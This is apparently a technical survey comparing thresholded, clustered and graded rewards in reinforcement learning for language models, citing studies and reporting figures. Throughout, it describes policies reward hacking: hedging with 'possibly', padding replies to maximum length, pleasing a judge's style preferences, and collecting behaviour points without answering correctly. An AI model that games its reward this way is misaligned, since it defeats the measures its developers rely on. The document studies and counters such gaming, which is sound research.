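| Score | Sign threshold | Clustering | GRPO advantage after clustering |
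|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1.8 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Clustering ignores the smallest gap here and keeps the two larger ones, which is the opposite of what the sign threshold does. It also doesn't need a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the clusters unchanged.

Ranks discard the size of the gaps between clusters, so an extreme outlier is only one step above the next cluster. If all the responses form one cluster, the group produces no update. This is right when the answers are equally good, but clustering, like the median threshold, cannot detect when every answer in a group is wrong.

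The tolerance $\Delta$ probably matters more than the dropout estimates. For Skywork V1, the researchers chose $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$ after testing on 13 handwritten prompts. If dropout gives each score a standard deviation of 1, two scores merge when they differ by less than 8.8. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the limit is 9.4. Varying the number of dropout passes between 3 and 12 also made almost no difference. Merging scores within a fixed distance might work as well without the extra passes, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

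### Clustering and a median cut on RewardBench 2

The researchers tested the method on the part of RewardBench 2 where prompts can have several correct answers. They treated all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and used a tolerance of 0.10, which suited the raw scores best in most cases. One baseline was a median cut, which gives 1 to answers that score above the prompt's median and 0 to the rest. The table shows discriminative ability followed by specificity, in per cent, for four publicly available reward models.

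| Reward model | Raw scores | Median cut | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 and 42.4 | 67.6 and 60.4 | 97.4 and 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 and 45.2 | 67.3 and 60.1 | 96.0 and 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 and 41.4 | 66.5 and 59.4 | 82.6 and 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 and 35.4 | 65.7 and 58.7 | 85.4 and 56.0 |

For Skywork V1, the average of the two measures was 70.8 for raw scores, 64.0 for the median cut and 74.9 for clustering. The order was the same for the other three reward models. Averaging repeated dropout scores without clustering them didn't improve on the raw scores, so the gain from clustering doesn't come from more precise scoring.

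The median cut does poorly mostly because it passes about half of the answers, however many are correct. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the reward model ranks both at the top. The median cut also passes two incorrect answers, so it separates only 8 of the 12 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or 67%. This would explain why all four reward models have almost the same discriminative ability after the cut, although their raw scores differ in quality.

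Another result supports this explanation. Skywork V1's raw scores put every correct answer above every incorrect one on 99% of the prompts, so a perfect threshold exists for nearly all of them. Splitting each group of answers at its median score achieved this separation on only 2.9% of prompts with each of the four reward models. These are probably the prompts where exactly half of the answers are correct. A developer therefore can't rely on a median split to find good thresholds, but the comparison doesn't test a threshold at zero or a threshold chosen with labelled data.

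Clustering also has a drawback, because it often gives a correct answer and an incorrect one the same score. The share of prompts on which every correct answer scored strictly higher than every incorrect one fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. The size of the improvement for Skywork V1 is uncertain. An appendix to the paper gives an average of 70.9 instead of 74.9 for clustering with the same number of dropout passes, and 70.9 is practically the same as the average for raw scores.

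### A reward model with a known flaw

To test whether clustering reduces reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues trained two reward models on deliberately biased data. Most of the comparisons favoured a response that followed its instructions over one that didn't. The rest, 10% for one model and 20% for the other, favoured a response with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" over an equally correct response in confident language.

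Policies trained on raw scores from the second reward model first got better at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged more. When asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, one policy inserted "possibly" into sentence after sentence. The policy trained on clustered scores hedged less and settled on a sensible answer by step 64. Training on raw scores also reduced performance with the 10% mixture, though without such obvious hedging.

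The researchers also tested clipping, which limits extreme scores. It worked well with the 10% mixture and very badly with the 20% mixture. Limiting the range of a reward evidently doesn't ensure that differences within the range reflect quality. Fu and colleagues also found this in their experiments with clipped rewards.

Clustering is well suited to correcting this kind of flaw. If one more hedging word adds less than $\Delta$ to the score, the hedged and unhedged versions usually land in the same cluster, so the policy gains nothing by hedging. This holds even after the policy has started to hedge, because the clusters depend on the gaps between scores within the group, not on their level. A bias larger than $\Delta$ would still put the two versions in separate clusters and reward hedging. The researchers averaged the results over three runs but reported them as curves without exact figures.

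### Training on existing reward models

The main training experiment used the same four reward models as the RewardBench 2 test. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest covered mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers trained with GRPO, sampled eight responses per prompt and ran each setting three times. They then tested each policy on IFEval, GSM8K and MATH.

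Four reward models, two KL penalties and three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons. Clustering was clearly better in 10, and the other 14 were within the margin of error. On MATH, where the untrained policy scored 47.2%, the means and standard deviations were as follows.

| Reward model | Weak penalty: raw | Weak penalty: clustered | Strong penalty: raw | Strong penalty: clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
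| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering helped most where training on raw scores had damaged the policy. With GRM and the weak penalty, training on raw scores lowered the policy's performance by nearly eight points, and clustering prevented most of this loss. With Skywork V1, whose raw scores already helped, clustering added only 0.7 to 1.6 points. Clustering therefore seems to help mainly by protecting the policy from a poor reward signal.

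For GRM, a stronger KL penalty gave much the same protection as clustering. Raising the penalty improved training on raw scores by 9.0 points, while clustering at the weak penalty gave a gain of 6.4 points. With the strong penalty, clustering added only another half point. But training on ArmoRM's raw scores was highly unstable at both penalties, and clustering kept the results much more consistent.

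The researchers report no significant losses, but two results for Skywork V2 weaken that claim. With the weak penalty, clustering scored 2.3 points lower than raw scores, which is more than either standard deviation, though the ranges overlap. With the strong penalty, one of the three runs collapsed. The mean and standard deviation imply that this run scored close to zero and the other two about 50%, a spread so large that the comparison could hardly have shown a significant loss. In the collapsed run, the policy had learned to answer the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual question, a failure the researchers also saw in runs on raw scores.

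The 24 comparisons also aren't independent, because they come from only eight pairs of settings, each tested on three benchmarks. All runs used the same base model and training method. Clustering removes many of the small score differences that GRPO amplifies, so some of its benefit might disappear under Dr. GRPO.

Clustering increased training time by 15% because of the additional scoring, reducing throughput from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute.

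The experiment doesn't show how a plain binary reward would have performed, because the researchers report no training run with the median cut or any other single threshold. They trained on raw, clipped and clustered scores, and tried the median cut only on RewardBench 2. Their theorem is about a binary cut, but their training results come from a method that can assign as many levels as there are responses.

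### Comparing answers with a reference

A learned judge's task is easier when it is given the right answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, gave a language model the final step of a response and an expert's reference answer, and asked whether they matched. The binary reward was the model's yes-or-no answer, and the soft reward was the probability it assigned to a match.

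The paper defines the verdict behind the binary reward as a random sample from the judge's output, so this reward differs slightly from a thresholded probability. If the judge puts the probability of a match at 0.7, the binary reward is 1 in 70% of cases, while the soft reward is always 0.7. The two have the same average, but the binary one is noisier. If the judge always gave its more probable verdict, the binary reward would be the probability thresholded at 0.5.

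The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with three policy-gradient methods and two judges. One judge was the large open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the other was a 7B model they had trained to imitate it. The test questions were 9,000 school maths problems and 6,000 college-level exam questions from many subjects.

| Training method | Judge | Maths: binary | Maths: soft | Many subjects: binary | Many subjects: soft |
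|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7% | 62.3% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5% | 62.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6% | 62.4% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0% | 62.9% | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0% | 61.3% | 29.1% | 29.0% |

The choice made little difference in maths. Su and colleagues suggest that the judge is almost certain when it compares maths answers, in which case the soft reward is itself close to 0 or 1. Exam answers in other subjects can express the same content in many ways, so the judge should be unsure more often. There the soft reward was ahead by 1.9 to 3.9 points with REINFORCE and RLOO. With REINFORCE and the 7B judge, it led in every group of subjects:

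| Subjects | Binary reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 29.0% | 32.7% |
| Social sciences | 29.1% | 32.8% |
| Humanities | 28.4% | 35.6% |
| Applied sciences | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Other | 24.8% | 27.4% |

The soft reward lost its advantage with REINFORCE++, where it tied with the binary reward under one judge and scored 1.5 points lower under the other. The researchers report one result per setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The size of the test set alone gives each multi-subject average a standard error of about 0.6 points.

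When the rewards came from a simple rule, soft rewards did much worse than binary ones. The binary reward checked whether the response contained the reference answer, while the soft reward measured how many words the two had in common. In maths, the binary reward led to 56.5% to 58.5% accuracy, against 41.7% to 46.2% for the soft reward. One policy trained with the soft reward ended below its starting accuracy of 43.4%. A correct answer with a long explanation shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference, so the soft reward penalises explanations.

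The evaluation gives little protection against exploitation of the judge, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test answers and the 7B judge had learned from its verdicts. A policy that learned to mislead the judge during training could therefore have scored higher on the test too. The researchers found that the 72B model's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). This makes serious exploitation less likely, but they measured agreement for the evaluation method in general, not separately for binary and soft rewards.

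Longer training with the 7B judge used only binary rewards. Accuracy on the multi-subject questions rose from 30.8% with 20,000 training examples to 35.0% with 100,000. It is unknown whether soft rewards would keep their lead in longer training, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit small differences in the judge's confidence.

### Empathetic dialogue

Conversation has no reference answer in that sense, because many replies can be good. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot to respond with empathy. They fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a preference reward model, on pairs of better and worse replies. The fine-tuned model ranked the better reply higher in 98% of test pairs, and in 78% of pairs with replies from a model that hadn't contributed to its training data.

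Despite this accuracy, the policy soon exploited the reward model. The preferred replies in the training data tended to be longer, and the reward model had learned to favour length. During reinforcement learning, the replies grew until they reached the maximum length.

The researchers compared three ways of using the same reward model:

- **Raw score.** Reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples.
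- **Probability of beating a reference reply.** It began after about 4,000 samples.
- **Binary reward for beating the reference.** It began later than with a continuous reward, though they show this only as a curve and give no figure.

The binary reward is in effect the reference-based threshold described earlier. Once a reply beats the reference, extra length adds no reward, but lengthening a weak reply can still make it pass, so a threshold would probably delay this kind of hacking without preventing it.

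Zhang and colleagues conclude that discrete rewards are harder to exploit. Their evidence is thin because they describe no repeated runs and don't report whether the binary reward led to better conversations before the hacking began.

A binary reward also failed in the same project. The team trained a second judge to classify replies as written by a human or a machine, and rewarded the chatbot when its reply was classified as human. A version of the judge given only the reply, without the preceding conversation, was right 91% of the time on test data, but the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that made little sense in context. Making the reward binary did not prevent this. Giving the judge the conversation as well made it slightly less accurate, at 89%, but led to a better balance between natural language and coherence.

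In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons before comparing two replies, a graded reward did better than a binary one. The binary version rewarded only a correct verdict, and the graded version multiplied that reward by a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. With the binary reward, training performance soon levelled off and accuracy on separate validation data later declined, while the graded reward produced steady gains. An incorrect verdict earned zero in both versions, so the graded reward only ranked responses within the correct class. HERO uses a reward model to do the same.

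### Rewarding responses without factual errors

The largest reported advantage for a binary reward comes from work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. For each response, a search program retrieves relevant passages from web pages saved in advance. The language model Qwen3-32B then checks the response for contradictions with these passages. The response earns 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise.

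They compared this with VeriScore, a graded reward. VeriScore breaks a response into separate factual claims, checks each one against retrieved passages, and returns the share of claims that the passages support. Qwen3-32B did the checking for both rewards. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and obtained these results:

| Policy | Measure | Before training | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
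|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | False claims in long answers | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Wrong answers to short questions | 68.7% | 62.2% | 41.9% |
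| Qwen3-4B | Average of ten general benchmarks | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval win rate | 41.7% | 38.4% | 43.0% |

Binary RAR reduced errors more than VeriScore did and preserved other abilities better. After training with binary RAR, Qwen3-8B made fewer claims in biographies, down from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy trained on VeriScore tended to write vaguer statements that were true but uninformative.

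Part of the drop in wrong short answers comes from the policy declining to answer. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing, and the test doesn't count it as wrong. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2%). The policy had therefore learned when to abstain without gaining or losing much knowledge.

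This behaviour depends on the KL penalty. Without it, a policy could earn the maximum Binary RAR reward by always saying "I don't know". With it, as shown earlier, the best policy keeps the relative frequencies of the responses that pass. It therefore abstains mostly on questions where the starting policy was usually wrong, because correct answers make up a smaller share of the passing responses there. Chen and colleagues observed the corresponding failure at a penalty weight of 0.001, where the policy wrote very short, uninformative responses. A weight of 0.003 prevented this.

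The researchers attribute Binary RAR's resistance to hacking to its binary form, but it also differs from VeriScore in other ways. Binary RAR penalises contradictions, while VeriScore requires support, so a true claim that the retrieved passages don't mention lowers the VeriScore reward but not the Binary RAR one. Binary RAR also judges the response as a whole instead of claim by claim.

Additional runs help separate these differences. When the researchers binarised VeriScore with a threshold of 0.5, the policy's general abilities still deteriorated, so binarisation alone was not enough to prevent this. However, the threshold was lenient, since a response could pass with almost half of its claims unsupported. Binary RAR accepts no contradictions, so a fairer test would require every claim to be supported.

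When they kept the whole-response check but asked Qwen3-32B to rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, the policy exploited the judge's preference for certain styles. This is better evidence for a binary reward, because the judge and the passages stayed the same. But the question changed along with the scale. A judge rating factuality may reserve the highest scores for polished or detailed responses, and it has less room to do this when asked whether there is a contradiction. A third variant, which rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, encouraged accurate but less relevant statements. The researchers report all three results in text and a plot, without a table of figures.

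Early stopping also complicates the comparison of general abilities. The researchers planned to stop training if a policy lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, but the VeriScore run with Qwen3-8B ended with an AlpacaEval win rate 23% below its starting value. The rule either didn't apply to that run or took effect too late, so it may not have limited losses equally for the two policies.

### Asking yes/no questions from the start

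A developer can also avoid thresholding preference scores by collecting yes/no judgements instead. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues take written feedback from people and extract principles that a response either satisfies or doesn't, such as accurate information or readable code. They train a reward model to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. Users can choose the principle when they apply the model, which isn't possible with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

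Such a model judges single responses, as an outcome reward model does, so its output has a natural cutoff, though that cutoff may not be well calibrated. A response can satisfy one principle and fail another, so a developer who cares about several principles still has to decide how to combine the judgments.

The researchers report better results than Bradley–Terry models trained on the same amount of data, with 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks for reward models and judges. They also used the method to train Qwen3-32B, which then matched or exceeded OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on general alignment benchmarks. These results support training reward models on yes/no questions, but they don't show whether the policy should receive the resulting probability or a thresholded version of it.

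### Separating the number of levels from other changes

Many of these comparisons change both the number of score levels and the question the judge is asked. Only a few keep the judge and question fixed and change just how training uses the answer.

| Graded reward | Discretised reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from four preference reward models | Ranks of clusters | Clustering was better or within error |
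| WorldPM's probability of beating a reference | 1 if the reply beats the reference | Reward hacking began later |
| Probability that an answer matches a reference | Yes/no verdict | Equal in maths, mostly worse in other subjects |
| VeriScore | 1 if the score exceeds 0.5 | General abilities still deteriorated |

As the earlier theory predicts, discretising helped with preference reward models but not with judges that compared an answer with a known reference. Preference reward models' scores depend on length, style and other features that a policy can change without improving its answer. When the judge has a reference, its uncertainty is more likely to reflect real ambiguity about correctness, and a wrong answer is harder to disguise.

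Four comparisons are too few to establish that pattern, especially since they also differ in task, training method and form of discretisation. The clustering result is particularly hard to transfer to the sign threshold, because clustering adapts to each group and doesn't need a meaningful zero. The binary reward in *Echo-N1* also differs from the sign threshold, because it compares each reply with a reference for the same prompt. None of these experiments thresholds a preference reward model's raw score at zero for every prompt and compares the result with training on the raw score.

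A direct test would compare policies trained on raw scores, calibrated probabilities, a sign threshold and clustered ranks from the same reward model. The KL penalty would need to be tuned separately for each version, since a stronger penalty brought most of the benefit of clustering for GRM. Running every version with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO would show how much of any gain comes from removing near-ties. Independent graders would have to assess the policies at several points in training, because a policy trained on a graded reward may do better early on but worse once it learns to exploit that reward.

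## Reports from practice: where thresholds have been used and why

Developers used thresholds on rewards long before they trained language models with reinforcement learning, and they usually reported why. Most of these reports are weak evidence about the effect of thresholds, because the developers didn't train a second system that differed only in keeping the graded score. Work on Atari games is a partial exception, since later researchers removed the threshold from the game scores and compared the results.

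### Game scores in Atari agents

DeepMind's early agents learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, with changes in the game score as the reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the same network and algorithm for seven games. Because some games award far more points than others, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. This made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. The 2015 version of the agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers.

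DeepMind's researchers used this sign threshold, which has a third level for zero, to keep the size of the updates manageable. Their reason had little to do with reward-model errors. A game score is exactly what the player is supposed to maximise, so the threshold discarded accurate information.

Clipping rewards could change how an agent played. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores, not how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, many times as much as a pellet, but both earned the agent a reward of 1, so it had no more reason to chase ghosts than to eat pellets.

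Their alternative, Pop-Art, rescales the network's prediction targets. DQN predicts future rewards, so large rewards cause large prediction errors and large updates. Pop-Art tracks the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets and trains the network on $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$, where $Y$ is a target. Whenever $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to points, stay the same. For example, with $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 20$, an output of 1.5 means a prediction of 40 points. If $\mu$ rises to 20 and $\sigma$ to 40, the adjusted layer outputs 0.5, which still means 40 points.

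Clipping only partly solved the problem of scale. Across 95% of games, typical gradient sizes spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art.

Van Hasselt and colleagues then compared clipped rewards with unclipped rewards and Pop-Art on 57 games. Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of them, but results on individual games changed a lot in both directions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. The researchers attribute the Pop-Art agent's worse strategy, despite its more accurate rewards, partly to the agents' short planning horizon of about a dozen seconds.

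DeepMind researchers later trained a single agent to play all 57 games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports the agent's median score as a percentage of human performance, with and without Pop-Art. The baseline was IMPALA, a system for training on many games in parallel.

| Training method | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | about 60% | close to 0% |
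| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Removing the clipping ruined performance without Pop-Art but lowered the score by only nine points with it. Most of the benefit of clipping therefore came from controlling the scale of the rewards, which a developer can do without discarding the differences in their size.

DeepMind originally clipped rewards to control their scale. GRPO already does this by dividing by the standard deviation, so DeepMind's reason doesn't justify thresholding reward-model scores with GRPO. It is a stronger reason with PPO, which has a separate baseline network that must learn to predict the rewards.

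### Filtering samples with a rising threshold

A threshold can also select training examples. Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) in 2023 and tested it on machine translation. The method samples many outputs from the current policy and scores them with a reward model. It then fine-tunes the policy on the outputs that score above a threshold, raises the threshold, and fine-tunes again on the smaller set that remains. After several rounds, it can sample new outputs from the improved policy.

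Filtering gives accepted outputs a weight of 1 and rejected outputs a weight of 0. Rejected outputs therefore have no direct effect on the policy, whereas GRPO lowers the probability of responses that score below the group's average.

Raising the threshold as the policy improves holds it to a stricter standard. This works as long as higher scores still mean better outputs. In the earlier example with rare, large scoring errors, that stopped being true at strict thresholds. Developers therefore need to check the quality of the accepted outputs each time they raise the threshold, because the scores of those outputs will rise whether or not their quality does.

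### Recognising success from images

Agents in visual environments often pursue goals that people can easily recognise but that are hard to define in code. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents at Google DeepMind to find and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. They used CLIP, a type of model that converts images and text into vectors and gives an image and its description similar vectors.

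Their reward compares the current image with the description of the goal and with descriptions of other goals. If $s_l$ is the similarity between the image and goal $l$, the method turns it into a probability

$$p_l = \frac{e^{s_l/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the goal and its rivals, and the constant $T$ sets how strongly the probability responds to differences in similarity. The agent receives 1 if $p_l$ exceeds a threshold, and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives 0 and continues.

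Some images might be more similar than others to every description, a kind of problem that also affects preference reward models. The comparison solves it, because adding the same constant to all the similarities for an image doesn't change $p_l$. The effect of a fixed threshold still depends on the number of rivals. Suppose $s_l/T$ is 2 higher for the right goal than for every rival. With nine rivals, $p_l$ is 0.45, but with 59 it is only 0.11, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept the image in the first case and reject it in the second.

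Checking for success at every step also creates more chances for error. If each unsuccessful image had a 1% chance of passing, and the errors were independent, an agent that never reached its goal would still receive a reward in 63% of 100-step episodes. Real errors are not independent, because successive images look alike, but a detector that runs at every step generally needs a stricter threshold than one that judges an episode once.

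Agents trained on this reward alone also improved on the true reward, which the researchers used only for evaluation. Larger CLIP models separated successes from failures better on recorded episodes and produced better agents. The researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget, although the CLIP reward remained inaccurate. They didn't train a comparison agent on the unthresholded probability, so it is unclear whether the threshold prevented hacking.

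### A strict threshold for robot videos

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, give a clearer reason for their threshold. They wanted to improve a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, on tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. Real attempts are slow, so they trained a video model to predict what the robot's cameras would show and used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task. A second model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, classified each video by whether the robot had completed the task. Only successful attempts became training examples for the policy.

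When the researchers asked the judge for a yes or no, it accepted too many failed attempts. They therefore accepted a video only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 hand-labelled attempts, 22 of which were successful.

| Result | Direct yes or no | "Yes" probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
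| Successes among accepted attempts | 65% | 83% |
| Total errors | 15 | 14 |
| $J$ | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The stricter rule made almost as many errors, but more of them were false negatives. This suits a filter for generated data, because a false positive teaches the robot to imitate a failure, while a false negative only wastes a video that the researchers can easily replace. By the rule given earlier, 0.8 would be the right threshold if the probabilities were calibrated and a false positive did four times as much harm as a false negative.

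Forty attempts are too few to establish the size of the improvement. If the stricter rule only removed attempts that the direct answer had accepted, it removed 11 of those 23, including six of the eight failures. Removing 11 at random would remove at least six failures about 7% of the time. The true false-positive rate under the stricter rule could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

Even a good judge can't detect when a generated video shows the wrong outcome. In 20 recorded clips, a robot failed to handle an object correctly. Given the same movements, a video model trained on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 cases. Further training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, reduced this to one. A judge that correctly recognised success in those 11 videos would have accepted movements that fail on a real robot, whatever the threshold.

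After two rounds, the policy succeeded in 86.8% of real attempts, up from 46.0% at the start. A policy fine-tuned only on successful real attempts succeeded in 75.2%. The difference suggests that the filtered videos were useful. It doesn't show whether 0.8 was a good threshold, because the researchers don't report results for policies trained with another threshold or with videos weighted by their "yes" probability.

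### Checkable answers in Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Developers of language models have often avoided learned scores altogether on tasks with checkable answers. In the last training stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI replaced the reward model with a program that gave a fixed positive reward for a verified answer and zero otherwise. The researchers also tried adding reward-model scores to the verified reward, but training on the verified reward alone worked better. They concluded that the scores seemed to add noise.

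Adding the scores ranks responses within the correct and incorrect classes, as HERO does, but HERO's developers reported a benefit. The two methods scale and combine the rewards differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

DeepSeek's researchers gave two reasons for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, with rule-based rewards. They had found that learned reward models could suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining a reward model takes extra computing power and complicates the process. They still used reward models to train the related DeepSeek-R1 for qualities such as helpfulness, which a program cannot easily check.

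Both teams avoided learned scores where they had a reference answer or another reliable check. Their reasons don't show that thresholding a learned score would have been enough, since a policy can still learn to write wrong answers that score above the threshold.

### A practitioner's advice, and a reward that failed

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training runs on one or a few GPUs, with unusual attention to those that failed. He generally advises using a continuous reward where possible, because binary rewards often give every response in a group the same score, leaving no differences to learn from. He accepts a binary reward if the task is truly pass/fail and the policy already succeeds sometimes.

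He adds that a graded reward should measure the goal itself, as box overlap does in the object-localisation experiment. A score that only tends to rise with quality needs safeguards against exploitation.

Verma trained a language model to answer questions with a search tool. A binary reward for correct answers led to a plateau and made training prone to collapse. He replaced it with F1, which measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer. He also added a bonus for answers that drew on the retrieved text and penalties for unnecessary searches, repeated queries and invalid tool calls.

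The policy learned to earn points for behaviour without answering correctly. At step 500, its average accuracy on separate test questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training reward was about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as answers grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so he concluded that the reward's structure was at fault.

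His solution was to make the points for behaviour depend on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

Here $B$ is the total for behaviour, including penalties. The following invented examples compare this reward with the plain sum $F_1 + B$.

| Answer | $F_1$ | $B$ | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, good search behaviour | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half right, good search behaviour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
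| Correct, no points for behaviour | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct, good search behaviour | 1 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

The plain sum gives a half-right answer with good search behaviour the same score as a fully correct answer without it, while the gated reward ranks the correct answer higher. Thresholding the plain sum would not have fixed this. At a threshold of 0.4, for example, even the wrong answer would pass. A developer therefore has to decide which quantity should determine success before choosing a threshold.

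Verma prefers this smooth gate to one that switches on only for correct answers. One of his reasons is that the reward stays differentiable, but policy-gradient methods don't need this because they use only the reward's value. His better reason is that a smooth gate still distinguishes between partly correct answers. However, the gate also cancels the penalties for completely wrong answers, so a completely wrong answer gets the same reward after 20 searches as after one. For web agents, Verma recommends applying penalties for invalid and repeated actions whether or not the task succeeds.

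Verma's comparisons support the gate, but less firmly than he suggests. The run without it did worse but did not collapse, while a run on F1 alone collapsed and made excessive tool calls. However, two evaluations of a later version of the agent gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the conflict. The failed run's fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is smaller than that gap, so its exact size is uncertain unless both figures came from the same evaluation.

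Verma also calculates how many runs a reliable comparison needs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation $s$, detecting a true difference $\Delta$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \cdot 2s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each version. With the standard deviation of five percentage points that he uses, a five-point difference takes about 16 runs per version and a two-point difference takes about 98. Other tasks may vary less between runs, but a developer who trains one policy with a threshold and one without it should expect to miss all but large effects.
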